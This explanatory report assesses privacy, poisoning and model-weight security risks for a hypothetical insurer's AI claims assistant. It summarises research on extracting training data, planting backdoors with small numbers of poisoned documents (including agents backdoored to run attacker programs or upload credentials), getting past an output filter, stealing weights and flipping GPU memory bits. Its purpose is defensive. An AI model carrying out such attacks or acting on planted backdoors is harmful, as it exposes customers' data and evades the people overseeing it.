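Developers usually train a large model on most of its initial text only once or a few times. Fine-tuning sets are much smaller, and developers often train on them repeatedly. In 2025, Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model once on a full dataset, and the same design twice on half of it, so that both processed the same number of tokens. The attack's AUC was 0.620 after one pass and 0.744 after two.

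The insurer has a further problem because its base model is public. An attacker can compare the probability of a ticket's text under the base model, which was certainly not trained on it, with its probability under the fine-tuned model. A large increase for that ticket but not for similar ones would suggest that it was in the fine-tuning data. This works only if the service returns the probability of each word.

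Repetition plays a part in all the experiments on extracting data from fine-tuned models. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* found that code models memorise their fine-tuning data, that duplicates sharply increase the leakage, and that smaller models leak more of this data than larger ones. The larger model leaked more in the Pythia experiments on initial training data, but a company can't assume that a small model will also leak less of its fine-tuning data.

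*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) has the experimental design closest to the insurer's case. The researchers fine-tuned two open-weight models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters on 14,500 ordinary Enron emails, plus target emails repeated different numbers of times. They used a fine-tuning method that takes little compute and is common in industry. They gave each model the text that preceded a phone number and checked whether it supplied the number. An attacker at the insurer could do much the same with the name and policy type of a known customer.

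*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that extraction increases sharply once a text occurs often enough, but that the threshold varies a great deal between models, and even between training runs. A limit on repetitions that worked for the last release may therefore fail for the next one. The insurer would do better to test each release, for example by adding invented tickets with made-up phone numbers to the training data, each repeated a known number of times, and trying to extract the phone numbers. Researchers call such planted texts canaries.

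Someone who obtains the weights of a fine-tuned model can also learn about its fine-tuning data by comparing them with the original model's weights. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that calculates a gradient for each document in a large public collection. The gradient is the direction in which training on that document would push the weights. The method then selects the documents whose gradients best match the change between the original and fine-tuned weights.

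A model trained on documents chosen this way sorted news articles by subject with 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly chosen documents and 88% for the expert benchmark. In a second test, on web documents, the method reduced perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 3.3 to 2.3, compared with 2.0 for the expert model. The thief of the insurer's weights would get public web pages that resemble claims correspondence, not the original records. Those pages might be enough to build a competing assistant, but they would not reveal a customer's address.

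### Deduplication, filters and differential privacy

Repetition makes extraction easier, so deleting duplicates before training helps protect a phone number that occurs in fifty tickets, provided the engineers find all fifty. It works poorly as a general protection. Nasr and colleagues compared ordinary Pythia models with versions trained on deduplicated data, and the deduplicated versions produced slightly more memorised text. At 6.9 billion parameters, for instance, 0.596% of the output tokens belonged to memorised passages, against 0.548% for the ordinary model. These totals cover all kinds of text, so deduplication may still have protected the most heavily repeated strings, but a deduplicated dataset can't be treated as a private one. Deduplication also doesn't change the number of training passes, so a ticket that occurs once in the file still goes through training three times if the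 engineers make three passes.

Output filters act later, blocking replies that match protected text. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one, and sometimes returned an empty answer with a note about recitation. Ahmed and colleagues got past it often enough to recover three quarters of a novel, mainly by adjusting the settings and the form of their requests. Models' own refusals were no more dependable, as GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later accepted an identical one. A filter for exact copies will also miss a ticket with a few words changed, and it does nothing against someone who has taken the weights and runs them elsewhere.

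A filter can also put the text it protects at risk, because it needs something derived from that text to check against. Liu and colleagues noticed that Gemini's filter named the book and the position of the match, and concluded that Google must keep copies of the books in its serving systems, though an index of fingerprints might be enough. The insurer had kept its tickets off the servers that run the assistant. A filter for ticket text would put the tickets, or fingerprints of them, within reach of anyone who breaks into those servers.

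The effect of a query limit follows from the formula for repeated sampling. A low limit makes it unlikely that an attacker will recover a text that takes hundreds of attempts, and these texts are the larger share. It offers little protection for a text that comes out on the first or second try, and an attacker can also spread attempts across many accounts.

Differential privacy is the only one of these defences that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in a single ticket. A training method is differentially private if, for every possible set of outcomes S,

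P(outcome in S, training on D) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome in S, training on D′) + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. In words, adding or removing one ticket can change the probability of any result only by a limited factor, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger protection. Engineers usually achieve this by capping the influence of each ticket on every update of the weights and adding random noise.

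The guarantee applies directly to membership inference. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of the tickets that were not in the training data can correctly identify at most 2.7% of those that were. The guarantee also limits extraction, by an amount that depends on ε. If a random six-digit claim reference occurs in one ticket, a model trained without that ticket would produce the reference about once in a million attempts. Training on the ticket can raise that rate to at most 2.7 in a million with ε = 1. With ε = 8, the factor e^ε is nearly 3,000, so the limit is about 3 in a thousand, and after some 335 attempts the guarantee no longer limits the chance of success. Actual leakage may be far lower, but "differentially private" means little unless the supplier states ε.

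The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If it covers single tickets and a customer has filed five, the effective ε for that customer is five times as large. Training this way takes more computation, because the software must cap each ticket's contribution separately, and the noise makes the model less accurate. Accuracy tends to suffer most on rare cases, because the method limits what the model can learn from any one ticket, yet the insurer may especially want the assistant to learn from unusual claims. Engineers can protect names, addresses and phone numbers more easily by deleting them before fine-tuning. The assistant doesn't need them to learn how experienced staff answer a question about a burst pipe, but the engineers have to find every one, including those that customers typed into the middle of a complaint.

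## How much training data must an attacker control to change a model?

Poisoning means adding or changing data so that a model later behaves as the attacker wants. Deleting names and phone numbers before fine-tuning protects customers, but it does not remove tickets written to poison the model. The amount of data needed depends on the behaviour. For a very simple behaviour, 250 documents in a corpus of 260 billion tokens were enough. To make a model reliably take a harmful action when given a cue, researchers simulating attacks have used from about a thousand fine-tuning examples to half a million web documents.

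### How a backdoor gets into the weights

During training, a model predicts each token of a text, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the actual next token a little more likely. To plant a backdoor, the attacker writes documents in which a chosen trigger comes before the behaviour they want, and each document strengthens the link between the two. The rest of the training data doesn't contain the trigger, so it does little to weaken the link. For the same reason, the poisoned documents have little effect on the model's behaviour when the trigger is absent. A model that had learned to approve claims containing the fraudster's odd phrase would still pass the engineers' tests, because none of the test questions would include the phrase.

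Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain share of the training data, such as 0.1%. That would make larger models harder to poison, because they train on more text. If a fixed number of documents is enough, a larger dataset gives no protection, and the attacker has more places to put those documents.

### 250 documents in 260 billion tokens

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the two assumptions against each other. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. Each document contained ordinary text, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then several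 hundred random tokens. They intended this to train the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

The researchers then gave each model 300 ordinary passages to continue, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of what it wrote. Gibberish has a high perplexity because each token is unlikely. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, to see whether more clean data would protect a model of the same size. With three random seeds for each setting, they trained 72 models in total.

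With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while the models continued the control passages normally. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The effect varied somewhat by model size at 250 documents. A chart published by Anthropic, the AI developer that ran the study with two British institutes, shows that the smallest model learned the backdoor last and ended with an increase of about 240, compared with 400 or more for the others. With 500 documents, the results for the four sizes were hard to tell apart.

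The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. Dividing that number by the number of tokens in each corpus gives the poisoned share. The last two rows of the table show how many documents the attacker would have needed if the attack's success had depended on that share.

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Share taken up by 250 documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
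| Documents needed for a 0.0035% share | 250 | about 5,400 |
| Documents needed for a 0.1% share | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |

Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model switch from English to German. When they varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Each example was less effective when many were packed into the same training step, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate updates.

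The share does matter to an attacker who just wants to make a model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training tokens and measured Δ, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. The results roughly followed a power law,

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. For a given model and training stage, a smaller ε means less damage, so clean text does dilute this attack. There is no trigger here, and the corrupted text has to compete with clean text about everything. The experiment didn't measure backdoors and doesn't contradict the constant-number result.

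### Harder behaviours and later training

Writing gibberish is about the easiest behaviour to plant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that success with gibberish in models of up to 13 billion parameters does not prove that 250 documents could teach a far larger model to steal data. Anthropic also calls this an open question. Souly and colleagues tested their pretrained models before the training that turns a model into an assistant. When they continued to train the German-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, and how quickly it did so depended on how they had planted it.

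In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harmful backdoor in models that were trained further after pretraining. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a user's computer. This later training used example conversations, preferences between answers and tasks with checkable results. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program the attacker had chosen.

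The backdoor survived all three stages. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path in the user's request, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. The smaller models did so on 51.9% and 13.1%. A rare string of characters in material the agent read triggered the command on only 10.5% of prompts, even in the largest model. Unpoisoned models never ran the command.

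That took about half a million poisoned documents. The largest agent ran the command on 1.4% of prompts with 2,500 documents and the rare string, and on 0.8% with 50,000 documents. Differences this small are probably noise from single training runs. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish. The set-ups differ too much for an exact comparison, but the result makes it hard to believe that 250 documents would produce a reliably harmful agent.

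Later training did remove most of a different kind of poison. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues taught models to favour one company over a competitor, for example Boeing over Airbus, in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, a 1.3-billion-parameter model favoured the attacker's choice 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Training on clean conversations reduced the difference to 2.6 points. For the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, the difference fell from 18.6 points to 7.4.

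Larger models lost more of the poisoned preference in this experiment, but kept more of the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' work. This may be because a preference without a trigger affects ordinary conversations, so training on ordinary conversations can correct it. Neither team tested a model with more than 4 billion parameters, so extending either trend to the largest commercial models would be rash.

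### How an outsider's text gets in

According to Anthropic, an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the training data at all. Someone who could guarantee that one poisoned page would be included could simply make that page longer.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways to poison training data. The first exploited image datasets that were only lists of web addresses with captions, from which users downloaded the pictures themselves. When a domain name on the list expired, anyone could buy it and serve different pictures. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a dataset of 400 million images for $60 a year. The second exploited the periodic snapshots of Wikipedia that developers train on. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the timing of each article's copy was predictable, so an edit made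 just beforehand would stay in the snapshot. The researchers did not poison any datasets themselves and found no evidence that anyone had used the expired-domain method.

Both methods rely on sources that the attacker knows the developer will use. Graf and colleagues instead looked at comment sections across the web. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from a large public web crawl. In simulations, the software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages concerned then passed the filters of an open training dataset. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

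0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

To get 250 poisoned pages into the data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, of which only some 6,000 would have comments. The attacker could automate the posting. But the researchers posted nothing on real sites, and their estimate leaves out spam protection that isn't visible in a page's code. The planted comments were only about 37 words, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments may have a much weaker effect.

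Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it, which is another obstacle for an attacker. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two thirds of the false claims about companies. These developers may therefore be well protected against the backdoor in the best-known experiment, but much less so against a plausible lie.

### Fine-tuning sets and user feedback

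The insurer's ticket archive contains far fewer clean examples than a web crawl, but this may do little to reduce the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success rate. They found similar results when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public interface.

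Fine-tuning is easier to attack mainly because an attacker's contributions are much more likely to enter the training data. A repair firm's reports routinely go into the archive, so the firm doesn't have to try 190,000 web pages. Fine-tuning is also often the last stage of training, with no clean stage afterwards to weaken the backdoor.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) measured the threshold in 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter agent, using a backdoor that uploaded the user's credentials once the system date reached a chosen year. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up nearly half the data, but it often did with about 1,000 or more. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports a similar threshold for another backdoor, between 640 and 832 examples. *SilentCall* varied the amount of clean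 data only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the Llama experiment, so it is weaker evidence that the number of poisoned examples needed is constant.

Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training loss, but the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%. Too much poison was also a problem for the attacker. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the working backdoors also activated without the trigger, which makes them much easier to notice.

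A contributor can also use poisoning to read other people's data. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) describes samples that make a model more likely to reveal a particular person's social security number from its training set. In GPT-2 Small, a very small and old model, 100 samples worked best. Fifty raised the probability of the number from 0.002 to only 0.09, and 500 or more weakened the attack. In the insurer's case, the attack might give someone who can only file tickets some ability to extract a neighbour's social security number.

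Attackers can also poison user feedback. Some developers use people's ratings of answers to train a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then train the main model to score well. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work that planted a backdoor by poisoning these ratings. An attacker's contribution can also multiply when operators automatically expand submitted data. *Rapid Poison* (2026) studies a safety filter whose operators generate several variations of each submitted example, so that 18 poisoned submissions become about 60 training examples, or 1% of the set. The insurer reuses logged conversations, which gives its customers a similar way to introduce poisoned data.

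### Filtering, hashes and provenance

If a filter removes a share r of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs n of them in the training data must get n / (1 − r) into the unfiltered data. If the attacker needs 250, a filter that catches 90% raises the number to 2,500, and one that catches 99% raises it to 25,000. These figures assume that the attacker can't predict what the filter will catch, but anyone can test text against a published filter.

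The form of the poison matters too. Hu and colleagues had far more success with documents that stated the malicious rule in ordinary prose than with sample conversations that demonstrated it, and the prose is also harder to filter. At the insurer, counting unusual phrases might reveal the fraudster's trigger, since it would recur in hundreds of tickets, but would miss a trigger that is common in honest claims.

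Changing the training procedure may also help. *PoisonForge* (2026) fine-tuned twelve open-weight models on data with 1% poison. Attacks succeeded much less often when the model learned to predict the whole text, including the user's question, instead of only the reply. This change is easy to try, though an attacker who expects it might adapt.

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If a dataset's maintainer publishes hashes, a user can tell when the picture at an address is no longer the one the maintainer saw. After Carlini and colleagues reported the expired-domain problem, six of the ten affected datasets adopted such checks. Three datasets released later still had none, and most download tools for two older ones did not check the published hashes.

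Strict checks also reject harmless changes, such as a resized picture. By August 2022, about 183 million of the 408 million images in one dataset had changed since its release. Strict checks would discard all of them, nearly half the dataset, though the researchers found nothing malicious in the sample they examined. Hashes don't help if the content was already poisoned when the maintainer collected it, as with a planted comment or a well-timed Wikipedia edit. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues recommended copying articles in random order or holding back recent edits until moderators have had time to undo the bad ones.

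Provenance records show where each piece of data came from, but not whether it is poisoned. A developer can use them to give less weight to pages that anyone can write on, as Graf and colleagues suggest. After an attack, the developer can also use them to find and remove everything a dishonest contributor supplied, then train again.

The insurer can use provenance records to limit how many tickets from any one repair firm go into a fine-tuning run. If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, this limit should work better than adding more clean tickets. The limit is hard to choose because the thresholds in these experiments range from about 100 to about 1,000 examples, and one fraudster may control several firms.

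### Looking for a backdoor in the finished model

Ordinary ability tests do not reveal a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean model. Pallakonda and colleagues found that safety benchmarks didn't separate poisoned models from clean ones either. Reading an agent's replies also didn't reveal the backdoor, because the agents never mentioned the upload in their standard tests.

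Three other methods did detect the backdoor, and they differ in what the defender needs. The first requires only the agent's commands. A small classifier checks each command before it runs and passes suspicious ones to a larger model, which decides whether the user's request justifies them. This monitor caught every malicious command and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. But all the malicious commands were identical, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle others.

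The second method requires access to the model's weights. At a high sampling temperature, the hidden behaviour sometimes appears without its trigger. An attacker who also controls the training can make this rarer. In one comparison, extra training reduced it from 1.28% to 0.66% of requests.

The third method compares the suspect model's weights with those of a clean model trained the same way. The insurer could easily repeat its training procedure, but it would first need a set of tickets it knew to be clean.

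Checking commands before they run works for an agent, but the claims assistant only writes text and has no commands to check. The nearest equivalent is a rule in ordinary software that sends every large claim to a member of staff, regardless of the model's recommendation. This rule would stop the fraudster's large claim even if nobody found the trigger.

The attacker could also be whoever trained the model the insurer downloaded. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly tested defences against outsiders who control 5% of the training data or less. A dishonest developer can poison any share of the data or edit the weights directly, so a defence that works at 5% may fail. The insurer's filters and provenance records cover its own tickets and would not detect such an attack.

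## Can model weights be stolen or altered where they are stored and run?

Anyone who gains access to the files that hold a model's weights can copy or change them. Researchers have also changed weights in a running computer's memory without opening the files. Very few thefts of weights are publicly known. The attacks on memory work only under particular conditions, although later versions have removed some of those conditions.

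### Why the files are worth stealing

Training a model produces a set of files, however much the developer spends. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US research organisation RAND of how to protect such files, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs and pays only to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but the structure of the weights may reveal it.

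A thief also escapes the provider's supervision. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes the same problem with models that anyone may download. Anthropic could ban accounts that had misused its Claude models because those models run on a system it oversees. When a model runs on someone else's hardware, its developer can't see the questions or cut off the user. The model also runs without the filters on the provider's servers, and whoever holds the weights can retrain it to remove any refusals it learned in training.

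At the insurer, only the fine-tuned version is worth stealing. A thief with a copy of its weights could run it on their own machine and try to extract the tickets it was fine-tuned on, with no query limit and nobody reading the logs.

### Where the copies are

RAND considers five environments where a developer has to protect weights: training, research, internal use, the public service, and the premises of customers who run the model themselves. During training, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a full copy of the weights, so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. Researchers copy the weights to fine-tune and test them. A busy public service runs the same model on many servers, and each loads the weights into the memory of its graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the model's arithmetic.

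The insurer has fewer copies, but probably more than its managers think. Each fine-tuning run leaves checkpoints, backups duplicate them, and the contractor that tests the assistant may have its own copy. Last year's checkpoint on an engineer's workstation is nearly as valuable to a rival as the released version. RAND counts extra, less secure copies as a separate route to theft and notes that they can defeat otherwise comprehensive security.

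### Attackers and security levels

RAND describes 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Most are also used in other thefts and break-ins, such as guessing passwords, bribing staff and stealing equipment. In the breach of the password manager LastPass, for example, the attackers got in by exploiting a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier. Only five of the methods are specific to AI, including exploiting flaws in machine-learning software and trying to reconstruct a model from its answers.

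RAND also sorts attackers into five tiers of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines a security level to match each tier. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: hobbyists and untargeted attacks | Access controls, multifactor login |
| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, monitoring of all copies |
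| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Staff use weights only through software that hinders copying |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on output rate, confidential computing |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

Eight of the 38 attack routes were probably out of reach for the three lower tiers of attacker but feasible for states. A company that has defended itself only against criminals may therefore have no defenses against these eight. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, its highest security level.

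These levels are based on interviews with 32 experts, not on trial attacks on real companies. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed a great deal about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether a company must limit access to its weights to a few dozen people at most. They generally agreed that insiders are a serious risk, which SL2 doesn't address at all.

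RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the scheme to the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. It keeps the five levels for weights, adds five parallel levels for this knowledge, and lists 44 routes by which the knowledge can leak. Know-how is harder to protect in one respect, because a researcher can reveal a training method in conversation, while weights are too large to pass on that way.

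### How long it takes to copy a model out

The size of the files gives the defender an advantage. If S is the size of the weights and r is the rate at which data can leave the network, the transfer takes

t = S / r

Transferring one terabyte out takes about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second. At 100 kilobytes a second it takes about 116 days, which gives the security team a far better chance of noticing. The table also includes two smaller files. The adapter, which some fine-tuning methods produce, contains only the changes to the base model.

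| File | Size | At 10 megabytes a second | At 100 kilobytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large model | 1 terabyte | 28 hours | 116 days |
| Model with 70 billion weights of 2 bytes each | 140 gigabytes | 4 hours | 16 days |
| Adapter | 100 megabytes | 10 seconds | 17 minutes |

Anthropic reports using such limits. It restricts the rate of outbound traffic and can block transfers whose unusual bandwidth suggests that someone is removing weights. It says it aims to lower the limits until removing a model undetected becomes very difficult, even for an attacker who has otherwise taken over much of its network. These controls are part of its ASL-3 Standard, which also includes a two-person approval system. The standard's security measures are meant to protect against attackers other than states.

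Some of the experts interviewed by RAND considered limits of this kind extremely useful and nearly harmless to normal business, while others considered them ineffective and very disruptive. The arithmetic gives some support to both views. A 300-word reply takes up about 2 kilobytes, so a limit of 100 kilobytes a second allows roughly 50 replies a second, before technical overheads, which is plenty for the insurer. A large provider would need many times as much. Its limit would have to apply to all its servers combined, because if each of a hundred servers had its own allowance of 100 kilobytes a second, an intruder who controlled them all could send 10 megabytes a second and finish copying the weights in 28 hours.

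A thief can also shrink the file by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which makes the model somewhat less accurate but cuts the transfer from 116 days to 29. An employee who carries out a disk avoids the network altogether. The transfer limit also gives the insurer little protection if its engineers saved the fine-tuning as an adapter, because a thief could then copy the only secret part of the model in 17 minutes.

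### The public record of theft

In 2024 RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cites news reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Weights can leak without a break-in, because someone with permission to use them can also pass them on.

In autumn 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to illegally access the companies' model weights, and details of their defences. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a machine-translated Reuters story by Alper, reported that few thefts of weights are known. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters'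 request for comment.

The small number is hard to interpret. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a victim may not notice. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public. It is also possible that thieves have rarely succeeded, or have found easier ways to get what they want. According to Alper, OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of Chinese companies training their own models on the outputs of American ones, which requires no access to the weights. Khanna asked about failed attempts as well as successful ones, so full answers to him would help settle the matter.

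Convictions for stealing AI trade secrets are weak evidence about the theft of weights. The stolen secret may be a chip design, a training method or a customer list, any of which an engineer can take to a competitor without copying a model's weights.

### Altered files

An attacker who changes the weights may do more harm than one who copies them, and doesn't need to transfer a terabyte of data out. The change can be made before the insurer even obtains the file. Most users download open-weight models from public hubs such as Hugging Face, where anyone can post an edited version. CBS News found more than 8,000 models there under the search term "abliterated", which means altered to stop refusing requests. The people who post those models disclose the change, but someone who had added a backdoor would not, and ordinary tests would probably not reveal it.

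An attacker could also replace a genuine file on the hub itself. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, according to the same CBS News article. The article doesn't report that they changed any models, but the break-in is a good reason not to rely on the hub alone.

The risk also depends on the file format. Some model files use pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as data. A program that loads a malicious pickle file may carry out those instructions, giving the attacker control of the server. The newer safetensors format prevents this by storing only the weights and a description of how they are arranged, but the weights themselves can still contain a backdoor.

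The file may also be unsafe as the original developer released it. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found in a joint report that models developed in China can differ in their behaviour and security properties in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. It also found that American companies use these models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. An insurer that doesn't record which base model and version it uses can't tell whether such a warning applies to it.

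### Flipping bits in memory

An attacker can sometimes change the weights without permission to write to them. Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge that slowly leaks away, so the hardware refreshes it many times a second. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows of memory so rapidly that neighbouring rows lose charge faster than usual, and a few of their bits flip from 0 to 1 or 1 to 0 before the next refresh.

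*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) describes the first such attack on a separate graphics card. The researchers used an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. The card's memory appears to track up to 16 heavily used rows in each bank, or section, and refresh their neighbours early. The researchers got past this defence by hammering 17 or more rows at a time. They searched four banks for about 30 hours each and found eight bits they could flip.

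A single flip can be enough because of the way computers store numbers. Many models keep each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign s, five for an exponent e and ten for a fraction m. The value of a typical weight is

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

If the highest bit of the exponent flips from 0 to 1, the exponent rises by 16 and the weight is multiplied by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,300. Flipping the lowest bit of the fraction changes the same weight by only about 0.00003.

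Lin and colleagues tested five image classifiers. Flips in the highest exponent bit reduced the accuracy of one of them from about 80% to less than 0.1%, while flips in the fraction had almost no effect. The researchers couldn't choose which bits in the card's memory were weak, so they kept moving the model in memory until an important bit landed on a weak spot. With one of the weak bits, eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99% of the models' accuracy on average.

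This attack requires the attacker to run programs on the same GPU as the victim and get the victim's weights into the right part of memory. Error-correcting code (ECC), which uses extra bits to repair single bit flips, also has to be off. Tests on two other NVIDIA cards, the A100 and the RTX 3080, produced no flips. Turning ECC on takes up about 6.5% of the A6000's memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3–10%, which seems a reasonable tradeoff for a company that shares its GPUs with strangers.

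*GPUBreach* (2026) describes a later attack that uses bit flips to corrupt page tables, the records that determine which parts of memory a program may use. The attacker can then read and write any of the GPU's memory and go on to take control of the main processor. Such an attacker could presumably copy the model's weights as well as alter them.

Two other attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, gained similar control. According to *GPUThor* (2026), both needed the IOMMU to be off, though Tom's Hardware's *New 'GeForge' and 'GDDRHammer' attacks can fully infiltrate your system* makes them sound unconditional. The IOMMU is hardware that restricts which parts of main memory a device can reach. The attack in *GPUBreach* worked with it on.

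*GPUThor* attacks cards that have ECC switched on. ECC repairs a bit flip that occurs alone, but it can fail if several bits flip in the same small block of data. The four earlier attacks produced only tens of flips per bank, and an attack that causes more has a better chance of getting past ECC. This makes ECC a less dependable defense than it looked in 2025.

### How much can a few flips do to a language model?

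Language models are larger than image classifiers, but their size may do little to protect them. *SBFA* (2025) claims that one well-chosen bit flip can break a language model, and cites earlier work in which three to ten flips caused large losses of accuracy. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025) also reports harm from single flips, in models stored as one file of several gigabytes. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) describes flips that make mixture-of-experts models generate text endlessly. These models send each token to a few of their many specialised parts, and the attack changes the component that chooses which ones. At the insurer, an assistant that never finished its replies would occupy the servers and keep other customers waiting.

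Making a model give a particular wrong answer is harder than breaking it. *TFL* (2026) allows up to 50 flips for a targeted attack, all in the model's last layer in its main experiments. It also describes a Rowhammer attack on a test machine where about 5.5 million bits could be flipped, compared with eight on the A6000. Fifty flips in exactly the right places may be possible with memory that weak, but they look out of reach on a card with a few dozen weak bits per bank. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) extends the idea to agents, whose several stages give an attacker more than one place to interfere.

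Bit-flip attacks pose little risk to the insurer as long as it runs the assistant on its own servers and lets nobody else use the GPUs. An intruder who could run programs there would probably find it easier to steal a password and replace the weights file. If the insurer moved the assistant to a shared cloud GPU, other customers' programs might be able to attempt the attack.

### Signing, encryption and confidential computing

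To sign a file, its publisher computes the file's hash and encodes the hash with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the file came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody has changed it since. A signature doesn't show what the publisher did before signing, so a backdoored model can have a valid one. The secret key is also an asset that attackers can target. RAND notes that attackers have repeatedly stolen or abused Microsoft's keys for signing software. Servers normally check a signature when they load a file, so the check won't detect a bit that flips in memory later.

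Encryption makes a stolen disk or an intercepted transfer useless without the key. But a server has to decrypt the weights to use them, so in an ordinary set-up they are readable in memory whenever the assistant is running. An intruder who controls the server can copy them from memory or use the server's access to the key to decrypt the stored files.

Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights while the model is running. The hardware keeps other programs, and even the machine's administrators, out of the memory the model uses. It also provides proof of which software is running, and the owner's system releases the decryption key only after checking that proof. RAND's experts strongly agreed that this would be a major improvement for weight security, but in mid-2024 they did not consider the technology ready for production.

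Confidential computing should also make bit-flip attacks harder. According to Lin and colleagues, NVIDIA's version gives a whole GPU to one customer, so an attacker's program can't share a memory bank with the victim's weights. They didn't test attacks on such a system. Even if the protection works perfectly, people can still try to extract training data through the model's replies. A flaw in the approved software could also expose the weights in protected memory.

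### When the base model is public

RAND leaves openly published models out of its study, on the grounds that there is no value in securing particular copies of something anyone can download. This is sensible for a study of theft, but the insurer still has to consider alteration. Customers depend on the particular copy that answers them, and the clean original on the developer's website doesn't help them if someone alters that copy.

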